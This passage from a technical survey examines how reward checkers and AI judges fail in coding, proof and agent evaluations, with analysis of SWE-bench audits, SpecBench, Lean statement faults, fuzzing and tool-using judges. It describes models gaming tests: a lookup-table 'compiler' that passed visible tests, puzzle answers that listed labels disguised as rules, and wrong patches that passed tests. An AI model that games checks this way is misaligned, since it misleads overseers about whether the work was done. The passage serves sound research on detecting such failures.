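Tests can also check for things that were never in the task description. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a human-validated subset of SWE-bench (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*). OpenAI's 2026 audit, *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, covered the 138 of 500 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any they flagged.

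The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details and rejected working code that did the job another way. One set of tests for pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a fix without a function of that name fails before any behaviour is tested. In another 18.8%, the tests covered more than the description. For example, a task from the algebra library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

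The audit found faults in 59.4% of 138 problems, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. The true share may be higher, because the audit did not cover the rest. The audit could also reveal little about lax tests, since it started from problems that a strong model kept failing. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for lax tests directly. According to Gupta and Joshi, an attacker that could revise its attempts found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, and on 18.4% with a single attempt. SWE-bench Verified therefore has some tests that accept wrong patches as well as some that reject correct ones.

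SWE-bench Pro, a newer collection with longer tasks, has similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. OpenAI has an interest in both audits because its own models lose points on faulty tasks.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) measures how much a visible test suite overstates a program's quality. It gives coding agents 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel, each with a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests, 59 per task on average, check single features, and the agents can run them as often as they like. The hidden tests, 93 per task on average, combine the same features as a user would. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The specification calls for these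 combinations, and a reference program for each task passes both sets.

The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly all agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so differences between agents showed up only in the hidden tests. Large gaps were more common on large tasks. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with reference programs under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks with reference programs over 25,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues fitted a trend in which the 90th percentile of the gap grows by 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, but size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

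One case involves a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. An agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up each input in the table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded the real compiler because the table scored higher.

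Zhao and colleagues call their measure the reward hacking gap, but that name seems too strong. The hidden tests are harder, so ordinary bugs will also produce a gap, and the team found few deliberate exploits among the programs it inspected. More often, the agent had written pieces of code that worked separately but failed together. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The visible tests are unsound whatever the agent's reasons, because a database that doesn't meet its specification passed them all.

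Adding combined tests to the visible set had mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely moved on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more tests help an agent that could do the work but had no signal to do it, and that they can backfire when the combinations are hard to get right.

### Checking proofs

A proof can cover every input at once. If the kernel of a proof assistant such as Lean has no bugs, it is sound, meaning that every proof it accepts is valid. It is complete only for proofs written in its own language, so a policy that solves a problem correctly but can't write the formal proof gets no reward.

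Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, trace a problem through five stages: someone states it in ordinary language, someone translates it into a formal statement, a model writes a proof, the kernel checks the proof, and a surrounding program reports the score. The kernel's guarantee covers only the fourth stage.

Most of the reported faults arise when a problem is translated into a formal statement. One statement about vector spaces omits the theorem's required condition that the space is finite-dimensional. Another problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where equality holds, but its formal statement includes only the inequality, which is easier to prove. A third statement has contradictory assumptions, so it has a trivial proof because anything follows from a contradiction.

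Lean's arithmetic can also introduce errors into a formal statement that are easy to miss. Its natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction stops there, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Division by zero also gives 0. A statement that reads like the textbook version can therefore mean something else, and the kernel will check it as written.

The team wrote programs that search for such faults and ran them on 13 released versions of five problem collections, about 10,000 statements in all. The programs reported 4,833 findings. Many of these are only warnings, and several versions contain the same problems, so the total is not a count of errors. For 398 of the findings, the programs formally proved that the statement was impossible to prove or empty of content. More than half of these, 208, came from ProverBench, a collection of 325 problems.

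Faulty statements can raise or lower a model's score. Neither of two models could prove any of 20 statements with proven faults. After the statements were corrected, one model proved three and the other proved two. Correcting statements in the ProofNet collection that were too weak lowered the models' scores. In training, an impossible statement wastes effort because no response can earn the reward. A statement that is too weak is worse because the policy gets full reward for solving an easier problem.

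Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, solved a formal version of an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal statement was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended. The system accidentally exploited this gap, which nobody noticed until it found a trivial proof.

The software around the kernel can also break soundness. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean let the `apply?` command report success although the kernel had not checked the proof in the ordinary way. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug. Another command, `native_decide`, relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and compiler bugs have produced proofs of false statements. A third risk is the placeholder `sorry`, which marks a missing proof but also lets later code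 cite the unproved statement as a fact. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that a training reward use a patched version of Lean, check which axioms each proof relies on, and ban such shortcuts.

Formal proof also works for software. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 formal specifications for programs. For each one, a language model writes the code and a proof that the code meets the specification. One task asks for a function that adds two binary numbers, stored as lists of zeros and ones. The specification requires that the result be a list of zeros and ones and that its value equal the sum of the inputs. Without the second requirement, a function that always returns an empty list would meet the specification, with a valid proof. Even the full specification allows extra zeros at the high end of the result, which is a specification gap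 only if the author wanted to rule them out.

A language model translated many of these specifications from another programming language. Bursuc and colleagues had a model compare each translation with its source, which can catch blatant failures such as a condition replaced by "true". They then inspected a random sample by hand and still found a handful of specifications with trivial solutions. Some had lost content in translation, and others were already incomplete when a person wrote them. The team also hid any unit tests from the model that wrote the code, then ran them on the finished code as a separate check.

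Someone still has to judge whether a statement matches what its author meant, and models do this unevenly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for mismatches in 92 problems with known labels. It found 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of those it flagged were real. It is therefore useful for deciding which statements a person should read first.

### A check that tested only the labels

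*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports the logic-puzzle study that Gupta and Joshi cite. Each of the 1,000 puzzles describes trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The policy must find a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car", and write it as a short logic program. The checker, which is repeatable and does exactly what its code specifies, runs that program on the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if it gets every label right.

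A rule can take many equivalent forms, so comparing it with an answer key would reject good answers. Checking the labels avoids that problem, but a policy can then pass by writing "train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound" and so on. This list gets every label right, but it contains no rule and couldn't be used to classify a new train. Some responses disguised the list as a rule, for example "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1", where each car belongs to one particular train.

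To detect these lists, the team also ran each response on a copy of the puzzle that renamed the trains and cars but kept their colours, lengths and other attributes. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, while a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. The team counted a response as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest 250 puzzles solved with a real rule |
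|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0% |
| Eight models classed as trained without RLVR | 0 | 0 to 14% |

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, but the table supports a weaker claim. Although all the models that took shortcuts are in the RLVR group, two OLMo models in that group took none, and the team had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. The two larger OLMo models give better evidence, because the team describes OLMo-3.1 as the same setup with more reinforcement learning, and only OLMo-3.1 took shortcuts.

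The strongest evidence is an experiment in which the team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps each, one rewarded by the original checker and the other by the check with new names. In the first run, the scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. Then the score on the original check kept climbing while the other levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the two scores stayed together throughout. Only the reward differed, so the looser original check very probably caused the shortcuts, but the result comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle.

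The first checker was sound and complete for the property "gives these trains the right labels". It failed only because of the specification gap between that property and finding a rule. The stricter check narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because a program that listed a distinctive combination of colours and lengths for each eastbound train would still pass after the names changed. That program would be no more a general rule than the list of names was.

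### Fuzzing a checker before training

A team needs information from outside the training run to find such errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record of a run gives no advantage in detecting wrong responses that the verifier accepted, and can be insufficient to determine the policy's true accuracy. Intuitively, this is because the record contains the verifier's own verdicts, and an undeserved reward looks the same as a deserved one.

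Fuzzing is a software testing method that feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to checkers for arithmetic answers, tool calls and short programs. Ray's method starts with tasks whose answers are known and generates responses with specific faults, such as two contradictory answers or a program that prints the expected output without computing it. Each response goes through the checker under test and a stricter one. If the first accepts a response and the second rejects it, that response is a possible exploit for a person to inspect.

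Ray mostly tested checkers with deliberate bugs, so their false positive rates, from 56% to 87%, are weak evidence about checkers in real use. The repairs are more informative. The loosest arithmetic checker accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses because it looked for the right number anywhere in the text. Requiring a marked final answer cut that to 28, checking for contradictory answers changed nothing, and a tighter numerical comparison eliminated the remaining 28. For tool calls, checking argument values helped most, cutting the number of wrong calls accepted from 374 to 187 out of 500.

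Simple searches found the bugs quickly. Random trials from a fixed pool of response templates found an exploit in the buggy arithmetic checker within two attempts 94 times out of 100. A search that kept and varied the highest-scoring templates reached an average reward of 0.97 from the buggy checker, but the strict checker accepted only 15% of its responses. When the strict checker gave the reward, the search averaged 0.76, and 76% of its responses were accepted.

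Ray also tested [math-verify], the library in Xin's audit, on 100 responses.

Math-verify accepted all 40 correct responses and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. In all ten, the right number appeared in the prose but the response never stated a final answer. These acceptances are errors if the stated property requires a marked answer, but arguably not if it only requires mentioning the right number. A checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted all 40 correct responses and rejected all 60 wrong ones, but it could read only 76 of the 100, against 90 for math-verify. A third tool, which validates JSON data, rejected all 80 faulty tool calls in its own test, but this perfect score is misleading because it failed to read any of them.

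Fuzzing and Xin's rewrites complement each other, since fuzzing mainly tests soundness and the rewrites mainly test completeness. Both take little enough compute to run before training. But fuzzing finds only the kinds of faults that someone thought to generate, and the stricter checker used to judge them may have the same specification gap. A fuzzer for the train puzzles could generate thousands of wrong labels without finding a fault. It would expose the shortcut only if its author had thought to submit a list of trains and had a second check that could distinguish the list from a rule.

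## Which guarantees survive when a model reads the tool's output

A tool-grounded judge uses a language model to choose what to run and then to read the result. A tool's guarantee covers its output for the input it received. That guarantee extends to the verdict only if the judge ran the right check, received the real output, read it correctly and drew the right conclusion.

The 212-word report on the town bridge had a limit of 200 words. A judge with a word counter that never miscounts could still approve its length in four ways. It could submit only part of the text to the counter. It could skip the counter and write "word count: 198" itself. It could run the counter properly but read the limit, printed beside the count, as the count. Or it could read 212 correctly and approve the report despite the 12 extra words.

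### What each step can lose

The table shows what breaks the tool's repeatability, soundness and completeness at each step.

| Step | Repeatability fails if | Soundness fails if | Completeness fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the question | The judge picks different inputs on different runs | The question is easier than the stated property | The question is stricter than the stated property |
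| Receiving the output | Delivery varies between runs | A failure message goes missing, or an invented pass replaces it | A pass goes missing |
| Reading the output | Repeated readings differ | The judge reads a fail as a pass | The judge reads a pass as a fail |
| Drawing the conclusion | The same reading leads to different verdicts | The judge accepts despite a fail, or infers more than a pass supports | The judge rejects despite a pass |

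Ordinary software can guarantee that the judge receives a tool's full output by running the tool and passing the output along. Otherwise, the judge may treat a tool call as real when it was only written out and never run. In *OmniStepBench* (2026), a second model flagged 143 positive scores as unsupported by the record of what an agent had done, and this error was one of the recurring patterns among them.

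Repeatability is the easiest property to restore. A designer can turn off the judge's random sampling and store the tool's output, but the judge then repeats its mistakes. Taking a majority of several verdicts helps only if the mistakes vary, because a vote cannot correct a miss that occurs in every sample (*trajectory-judge*, 2026).

After a judge reaches a conclusion, software still has to record it. In a case from *AJ-Bench* (2026), a judge searched for a file that an agent should have created and stated that it didn't exist, yet the recorded verdict was a pass. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a program that searched a judge's text for CORRECT before searching for INCORRECT. Because INCORRECT contains CORRECT, the program recorded every INCORRECT as CORRECT. The program was perfectly repeatable, but none of its 200 recorded verdicts was INCORRECT.

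### How much a fallible reader costs

Suppose a tool passes correct responses at rate *t* and wrong ones at rate *f*, so its J is *t* − *f*. The model reading the tool's report then accepts the response after a "fail" with probability *a* and rejects it after a "pass" with probability *b*. Assume for now that *a* and *b* depend only on the report, not on whether the response is correct. A badly chosen question changes *t* and *f*, because the tool then tests something else. Errors at later steps change *a* and *b*.

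The judge accepts a response if the tool passes it and the reader agrees, or if the tool fails it and the reader overrules the tool:

correct responses accepted = t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a

wrong responses accepted = f(1 − b) + (1 − f)a

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the combined index:

(t − f)(1 − b) − (t − f)a = J(1 − a − b)

Suppose a tool passes 95% of correct responses and 2% of wrong ones, so J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is 0.93. The model that reads its output accepts 10% of the responses the tool fails (a = 0.10) and rejects 5% of those it passes (b = 0.05). Of 1,000 wrong responses, the tool passes 20, of which the model accepts 19, and fails 980, of which the model accepts 98. The false positive rate therefore rises almost sixfold, from 2% to 11.7%. The model accepts 90.75% of correct responses, so J falls by only 15%, to 0.79 (0.93 × 0.85).

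A better tool can't fix this. The second line above can also be written as a + f(1 − a − b), which equals *a* when the tool makes no false positives at all. As long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1, the combined rate can't fall below *a*. Improving the reader helps more:

| Design | False positives | J |
|---|---|---|
| Original tool and reader | 11.7% | 0.79 |
| Perfect tool, original reader | 10.0% | 0.85 |
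| Original tool, *a* halved to 0.05 | 6.8% | 0.84 |
| Original tool, reader cannot overrule a "fail" | 1.9% | 0.88 |

### When the reader's errors depend on the response

The reader's errors are rarely completely independent of whether the response is correct, and this dependence can help or hurt. A good reader can notice that a checker rejected 0.50 only because the key says 1/2. Suppose the reader overturns 80% of the tool's fails on correct responses and 2% of its fails on wrong ones. Suppose it also overturns 1% of the tool's passes on correct responses and 50% of its passes on wrong ones. The reader then accepts 98% of correct responses and 3% of wrong ones, which gives it a J of 0.95, higher than the tool's 0.93. The possibility of such an improvement is the main reason to have a model read the tool's output.

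The opposite happens if wrong responses are more persuasive. If the original reader overruled 30% of the fails on wrong responses instead of 10%, false positives would reach 31% and J would drop to 0.59. At about 91%, J would be zero, even though the tool would be as accurate as before. Measuring *a* once is therefore not enough, because it can change when the policy starts to write different responses.

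Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found such changes in judges of coding patches. The study compared three fixed judges' verdicts with real test results for patches from 35 public agent submissions on 250 SWE-bench Verified issues. All three judges' error rates depended on which agent had written the patch, even after Li accounted for the task and the test result. In a follow-up on the same issues with eight configurations of another agent system, OpenHands, the judges accepted a larger share of failing patches from more capable agents. The average rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. J fell almost as regularly as capability increased.

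These judges saw only the patches, without any tool output, so the result doesn't measure *a*. But it casts doubt on the assumption that *a* is constant, because a model reading tool output usually sees the response too.

### Letting a program decide

A designer can reverse the order, so that a model extracts facts and a program computes the verdict from them. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviews the actions of AI agents this way. A model splits the user's request into small questions about the record of the agent's actions, most with yes-or-no answers, and writes a rule that combines the answers. Code reads any facts stored in fixed fields, such as prices, and a model answers the remaining questions. The rule is written in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and the Z3 solver checks whether the facts satisfy it.

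In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and, if flying, a hotel stay that starts on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. The $750 total is within budget, but the hotel stay starts a day before the flight lands, so the verdict is a violation.

The solver checks the rule exactly. But the rule in this example only requires the hotel booking to start on or after the arrival date, so a booking from 20 March would also pass, although the user asked for the day of arrival. The solver can't detect this specification gap because it receives only the rule.

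The learned steps are therefore choosing the facts, wording the rule and answering questions that code can't settle. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the system's remaining errors to splitting up the request and extracting the facts. Small extraction errors also compound when a rule depends on several facts. One rule flags an agent as deceptive if a tool failed, the agent still gave a substantial answer, and it didn't disclose the failure. If the model gets each fact right 97% of the time, independently, it gets all three right about 91% of the time.

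The team compared this design with ordinary judges on three collections of agent records, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge model throughout. These are average accuracies over seven agents, in per cent:

| Method | Agent-SafetyBench (safety) | VitaBench (user constraints) | Deceivers (invented results) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges the raw record | 59.9 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| Model judges an organised record | 65.3 | 67.3 | 73.9 |
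| Model writes and runs a Python check | 66.4 | 69.8 | 74.7 |
| FormalJudge | 76.2 | 74.8 | 93.7 |

The second and last rows come closest to comparing the two orders of work. In the second row, a program prepares the facts and a model decides. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models can find the facts but combine them badly, and that a solver fixes this. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because FormalJudge also asks many narrow questions where the other judge makes one broad assessment. A few lines of Python could also evaluate the deception rule from the same facts and get the same result. The appendix describes a fairer comparison, a model that extracts facts and then reasons over them without a solver, but the main results include no figures for it.

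"Accuracy" here often means agreement with other models. The general protocol treats the majority verdict of three frontier models as the truth, and one of the three is Claude Opus 4.5, which is also the judge. Deceivers has more reliable labels because the team deliberately broke the agents' tools, so it knew which records should contain invented results. On those records, even a judge with 7 billion parameters was over 90% accurate on agents ten times its size. This is good evidence that narrow questions are easier for a judge to answer, although the rules describe much the same faults that the team had deliberately caused.

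Zhou and colleagues also call the design immune to persuasion. That is true of the solver, which never sees the agent's prose. But the model that extracts the facts has to read the agent's answer to determine whether the agent disclosed a problem.

A model can also read the program's output. For VitaBench, the appendix lists an "aggregator" language model alongside the models that write the rules and assess meaning. In an experiment where agents revised their work using FormalJudge's feedback, a separate model gave the final pass or fail. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes a system in which models extract the facts of a case, a solver checks them against statutes, and another model writes the verdict. The loss from *a* and *b* applies again wherever a model can overrule the program.

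*Lean4Agent* (2026) instead assigns each condition to either a program or a model. Lean or Python checks the conditions that the designer can state formally, and a model judges those that exist only in ordinary language, sometimes after reading error messages from tests. The program's guarantee therefore applies only to the part of the verdict that Lean or Python checks.

### A statistical limit on wrong verdicts

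Another approach is to limit how often the reader makes mistakes. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, apply it to models that judge factual answers without an answer key. The judge first assesses an answer from memory. Its uncertainty is lowest when it assigns nearly all the probability to "true" or nearly all to "false", and highest when it assigns 50% to each. If the uncertainty is below one threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise it searches the web, gives the judge the top three results and asks again. It accepts the new verdict if the uncertainty is below a second threshold, and abstains if not.

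The team sets both thresholds on a calibration set of answers already labelled correct or wrong. They aim to ensure, with confidence 1 − δ, that at most a share α of the accepted verdicts are wrong. Because the error rate on a sample may be low by chance, the method uses an upper confidence limit on that rate. For example, with 10 wrong verdicts among 200 accepted ones, the observed rate is 5% but the 95% upper limit is about 8%, so these thresholds would qualify for α = 0.10 but not for α = 0.05.

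The limit covers wrong acceptances and wrong rejections together, so a judge with a low error rate can still give many undeserved rewards. Suppose the system accepts 100 of the judge's verdicts, 10 on correct answers and 90 on wrong ones. If the judge approves all 10 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, its error rate is 10%, but half the rewards are undeserved. A judge that rejected all 100 answers would have the same error rate and a J of zero.

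The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the later cases are independent draws from the same distribution. It also assumes that the same question and answer always produce the same search results, uncertainty and verdict, and that the thresholds were fixed in advance. In practice, the team searches for the pair of thresholds that accepts the most verdicts, which makes it more likely that a pair qualifies by chance. A stricter version corrects for this search, but at α = 0.20 it cut the share of accepted verdicts from 82% to 5% on the Natural Questions collection and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The main results use the uncorrected search, which the proof doesn't cover, though their average error rates stayed at or below the target in every configuration.

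In the main results, another language model labeled each answer by whether it matched the reference, so the limit applies to disagreement with that model's labels.

On HotpotQA at α = 0.20, adding a web search step raised one judge's share of accepted verdicts from 5% with memory alone to 74%. Most of the increase came from the second prompt used in that step, rather than from the retrieved evidence, which Badshah and colleagues credit. In their control, the second prompt with no search results reached 57%, so the evidence added only 17 points.

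They sort the errors that remain after a search into four classes, most of which match steps in the inheritance argument:

- *Off-topic retrieval*: an ambiguous question leads the search to the wrong pages.
- *Insufficient evidence*: the results are relevant but lack the fact that the judge needs.
- *Judge reasoning error*: the results contain the fact, but the judge still gets the verdict wrong, for instance by rejecting an answer because its exact words don't appear.
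- *Disagreement over the label*: the answer means nearly the same as the reference, but the labelling method counts it as different.

The statistical limit applies to the total and doesn't show which of these errors a system makes.

### Why the limit can fail during training

Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches about three months later. Many of the pages had changed, but the error rates stayed below their targets on both collections they tried. They didn't test changing the model that writes the answers, as reinforcement learning does at every update, and they state that any such change requires new calibration.

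Training also shifts answers toward those the judge wrongly approves. Suppose 1% of answers cite an invented source, and the judge wrongly but confidently approves 90% of these. It errs on 4% of all other answers. If the system accepts every verdict, the overall error rate is about 4.9%, within a limit of 5%. Training then reinforces the invented sources because they earn rewards, until they appear in 30% of answers. The overall error rate is now about 30%, although the judge, the thresholds and the error rate on each kind of answer have not changed.

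The same problem arises in research on control and safe exploration. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that a threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next, and adds a margin for the difference between them. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) instead limit how much the policy can change. If the new policy is never more than β times as likely as the calibration policy to give any particular response, no kind of response can become more than β times as common. With β = 5, answers with the invented sources could rise from 1% to at most 5%. The KL penalty used in training doesn't guarantee this, because it limits an average and individual responses can still become much more likely.

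A small β forces the policy to stay close to where it started, while a large β may require many more labelled examples, as *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes for large differences between the two distributions. Prinster and colleagues control the average risk over possible calibration sets. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep the risk of each selected policy below the limit with high probability, but its guarantee holds only as the number of rounds grows large, and it assumes a safe policy to fall back on. These methods also need to observe the true losses, but developers often use a judge because they lack true labels.

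Correcting a judge's scores with labels from an old policy can be worse than making no correction. Suppose a judge accepted 90% of the old policy's correct responses and 30% of its wrong ones. If it accepts 65% of a new policy's responses, the standard correction gives a success rate of (0.65 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 58%. But if the judge now accepts 40% of wrong responses, the true rate is 50%. In Li's main experiment, correcting with the previous version's error rates raised the average error in comparisons between agent versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Part of that increase is sampling noise, which the division magnifies. None of these agents had trained against the judges, so old calibration can mislead even when training hasn't selected for the judges' mistakes. Li recommends labelling a sample of current outputs from both versions instead.

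## Where tool-using judges go wrong

In one task from *AJ-Bench*, a benchmark for judges that can use tools, an agent must find three films that opened on the same day of 2024 in the United States and mainland China. One answer lists *The Beekeeper*, with the date 12 January 2024 and links to its sources. A judge checking this item goes through six steps. It decides to look the date up, chooses which pages to open, receives the pages, reads the dates on them, concludes that they match, and records its verdict, a 1 for "correct". Every step worked here, although the judge opened only pages that the answer had cited.

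*AJ-Bench* lists Themis (2023), a tool-augmented reward model, among systems that used tools such as calculators and code execution, mostly on reasoning problems. Later judges can also operate a browser, a database or an office program, so they have more evidence to check and more chances to make mistakes.

### How much access to the environment helps

*AJ-Bench* has 155 tasks and 516 recorded attempts at them. The tasks cover web search, data systems (folders of files and PostgreSQL databases) and office programs (presentations, Word documents and spreadsheets). For the data and office tasks, *AJ-Bench* replays the agent's actions to restore the final state of the files, database or program, which the judge can then inspect. A judge without tools sees only the record of the attempt. People checked most of the labels for whether an attempt succeeded, but the labels for "wide" search tasks,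 which ask for many items at once, come from a majority vote of six language models.

With tools, GPT-5 mini's F1 score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The team concludes that its tool-using judges consistently outperform the best judges without tools, but only DeepSeek-V3.2 did. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, which is above GPT-5 mini with tools and slightly below DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools.

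F1 is also a forgiving measure here, because it gives no credit for rejecting a failed attempt. In the "deep" search tasks, which need several steps of research, the published error rates imply that about two-thirds of the items are correct. A judge that accepted everything would therefore score about 80, and DeepSeek with tools scored 82.1. The error rates themselves are more informative. These are DeepSeek's, in per cent:

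| Tasks | False positives, no tools | False positives, tools | False negatives, no tools | False negatives, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 44.3 | 40.6 | 30.2 | 17.4 |
| Deep search | 20.6 | 36.1 | 49.3 | 17.4 |
| Files | 49.8 | 49.3 | 30.5 | 8.6 |
| Databases | 69.8 | 56.6 | 11.4 | 6.4 |
| Presentations | 11.1 | 11.1 | 54.0 | 20.6 |
| Word documents | 38.9 | 27.8 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| Spreadsheets | 33.3 | 19.3 | 28.1 | 21.1 |

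Tools raised J for both judges on all seven kinds of task, but most of DeepSeek's improvement came from accepting more correct attempts. Averaged over the seven kinds, its false negative rate fell from 33% to 15%, while its false positive rate fell only from 38% to 34%. GPT-5 mini improved more evenly, by 11 points on false positives and 13 on false negatives. On file tasks, DeepSeek still accepted half of the failed attempts, even though it could open every file. That would be a serious weakness in training, where false positives are the errors that a policy can learn to produce.

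The gains also depend on the model and the software around it. With tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7. GPT-5 mini scored 60.8 on wide search without tools, 65.9 with tools in the framework used for the main results, and 51.1 with tools in ReAct, a framework in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action.

### Deciding whether to use a tool

Some systems make this decision in a separate step. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes RewardAgent, which compares two responses to the same instruction. A *router*, a language model given a short description of each available check, reads the instruction and chooses which to run. It should choose a factuality check if the response is likely to make claims about the world, and a constraint check if the instruction limits things like length, keywords or format. RewardAgent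 then adds the results to the score from an ordinary preference model.

Peng and colleagues measured how much wrong routing hurts performance by sending each test set to the appropriate check themselves. They sent the chat part of RM-Bench and the knowledge part of JudgeBench to the factuality check. Both benchmarks consist of pairs of responses in which one is better, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model behind RewardAgent | Routing | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
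|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | By the router | 73.1 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | By hand | 76.7 | 70.1 |
| Llama3-8B | By the router | 66.4 | 52.9 |
| Llama3-8B | By hand | 79.5 | 73.1 |

Routing errors lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 2 to 4 points and Llama3-8B's by 13 to 20. The Llama3-8B figure warrants some caution, since it would mean that the smaller model judges facts better than GPT-4o mini when it doesn't have to do the routing. The comparison also doesn't show whether the router skipped necessary checks or added unnecessary ones.

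In *AJ-Bench*, where the judge makes the decision itself, missing tool calls account for at most 22% of DeepSeek's wrong verdicts on any kind of task, or 27% when the model reasons at length first. Choosing the wrong tool accounts for at most 3%.

A judge can also call tools too often. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, gave several judges a Python interpreter and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they had not trained for the task, sometimes did worse with it. They attribute this to the model sometimes making so many calls that it reached the turn limit and failed to finish properly. A higher limit might help, since *AJ-Bench* found that DeepSeek's scores rose as the limit increased, with the largest gains at low limits. But more turns take more compute, and a judge that keeps calling tools will eventually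 reach any limit.

### Asking the question

RewardAgent's factuality check covers only claims on which the two responses disagree. A model identifies the most important difference between their claims and writes a search query to settle it. It then takes evidence from a web search or its own knowledge and scores each response for accuracy. If two reports on a town bridge gave the same opening date but different closure dates, the check would verify only the closure date. This saves many searches, but it misses errors that both responses share. Missing them is harmless when the judge only has to rank the pair, but it can mislead someone who uses the score as a measure of accuracy.

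The search engine mostly made this check less accurate. The overall score in this table is a percentage and also includes the constraint tests described below.

| Model and source of evidence | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, own knowledge | 86.0 | 60.2 | 68.2 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, web search | 84.2 | 59.7 | 60.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama3-8B, own knowledge | 79.3 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 63.2 |
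| Llama3-8B, web search | 76.0 | 49.9 | 55.2 | 62.5 |

Peng and colleagues suggest noisy or irrelevant search results as one possible reason and leave the analysis to future work. This explanation is plausible because a query about a subtle point can easily return pages that don't address it.

Another explanation fits about as well. In this design the search results replace the model's own knowledge instead of adding to it, so a model that already knew the answer can do worse. That would explain why GPT-4o mini lost 7.5 points on JudgeBench while Llama3-8B, which had been close to guessing, gained 2.3. But on RM-Bench Llama3-8B lost more than GPT-4o mini did, which counts against this explanation. Testing either explanation would require checking whether the search results contained the needed fact, and running a version that used both the results and the model's own knowledge.

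Part of the drop may also be chance. The team's third collection, IFBench, tests whether responses obey constraints such as a word limit, so web search should hardly matter. But turning it on lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 78.7% to 68.1% on the easiest 47 pairs and raised it from 69.2% to 80.5% on the next 133. Since such a change can move scores by about 11 points in either direction, a 7.5-point drop on a different collection is weaker evidence than it appears.

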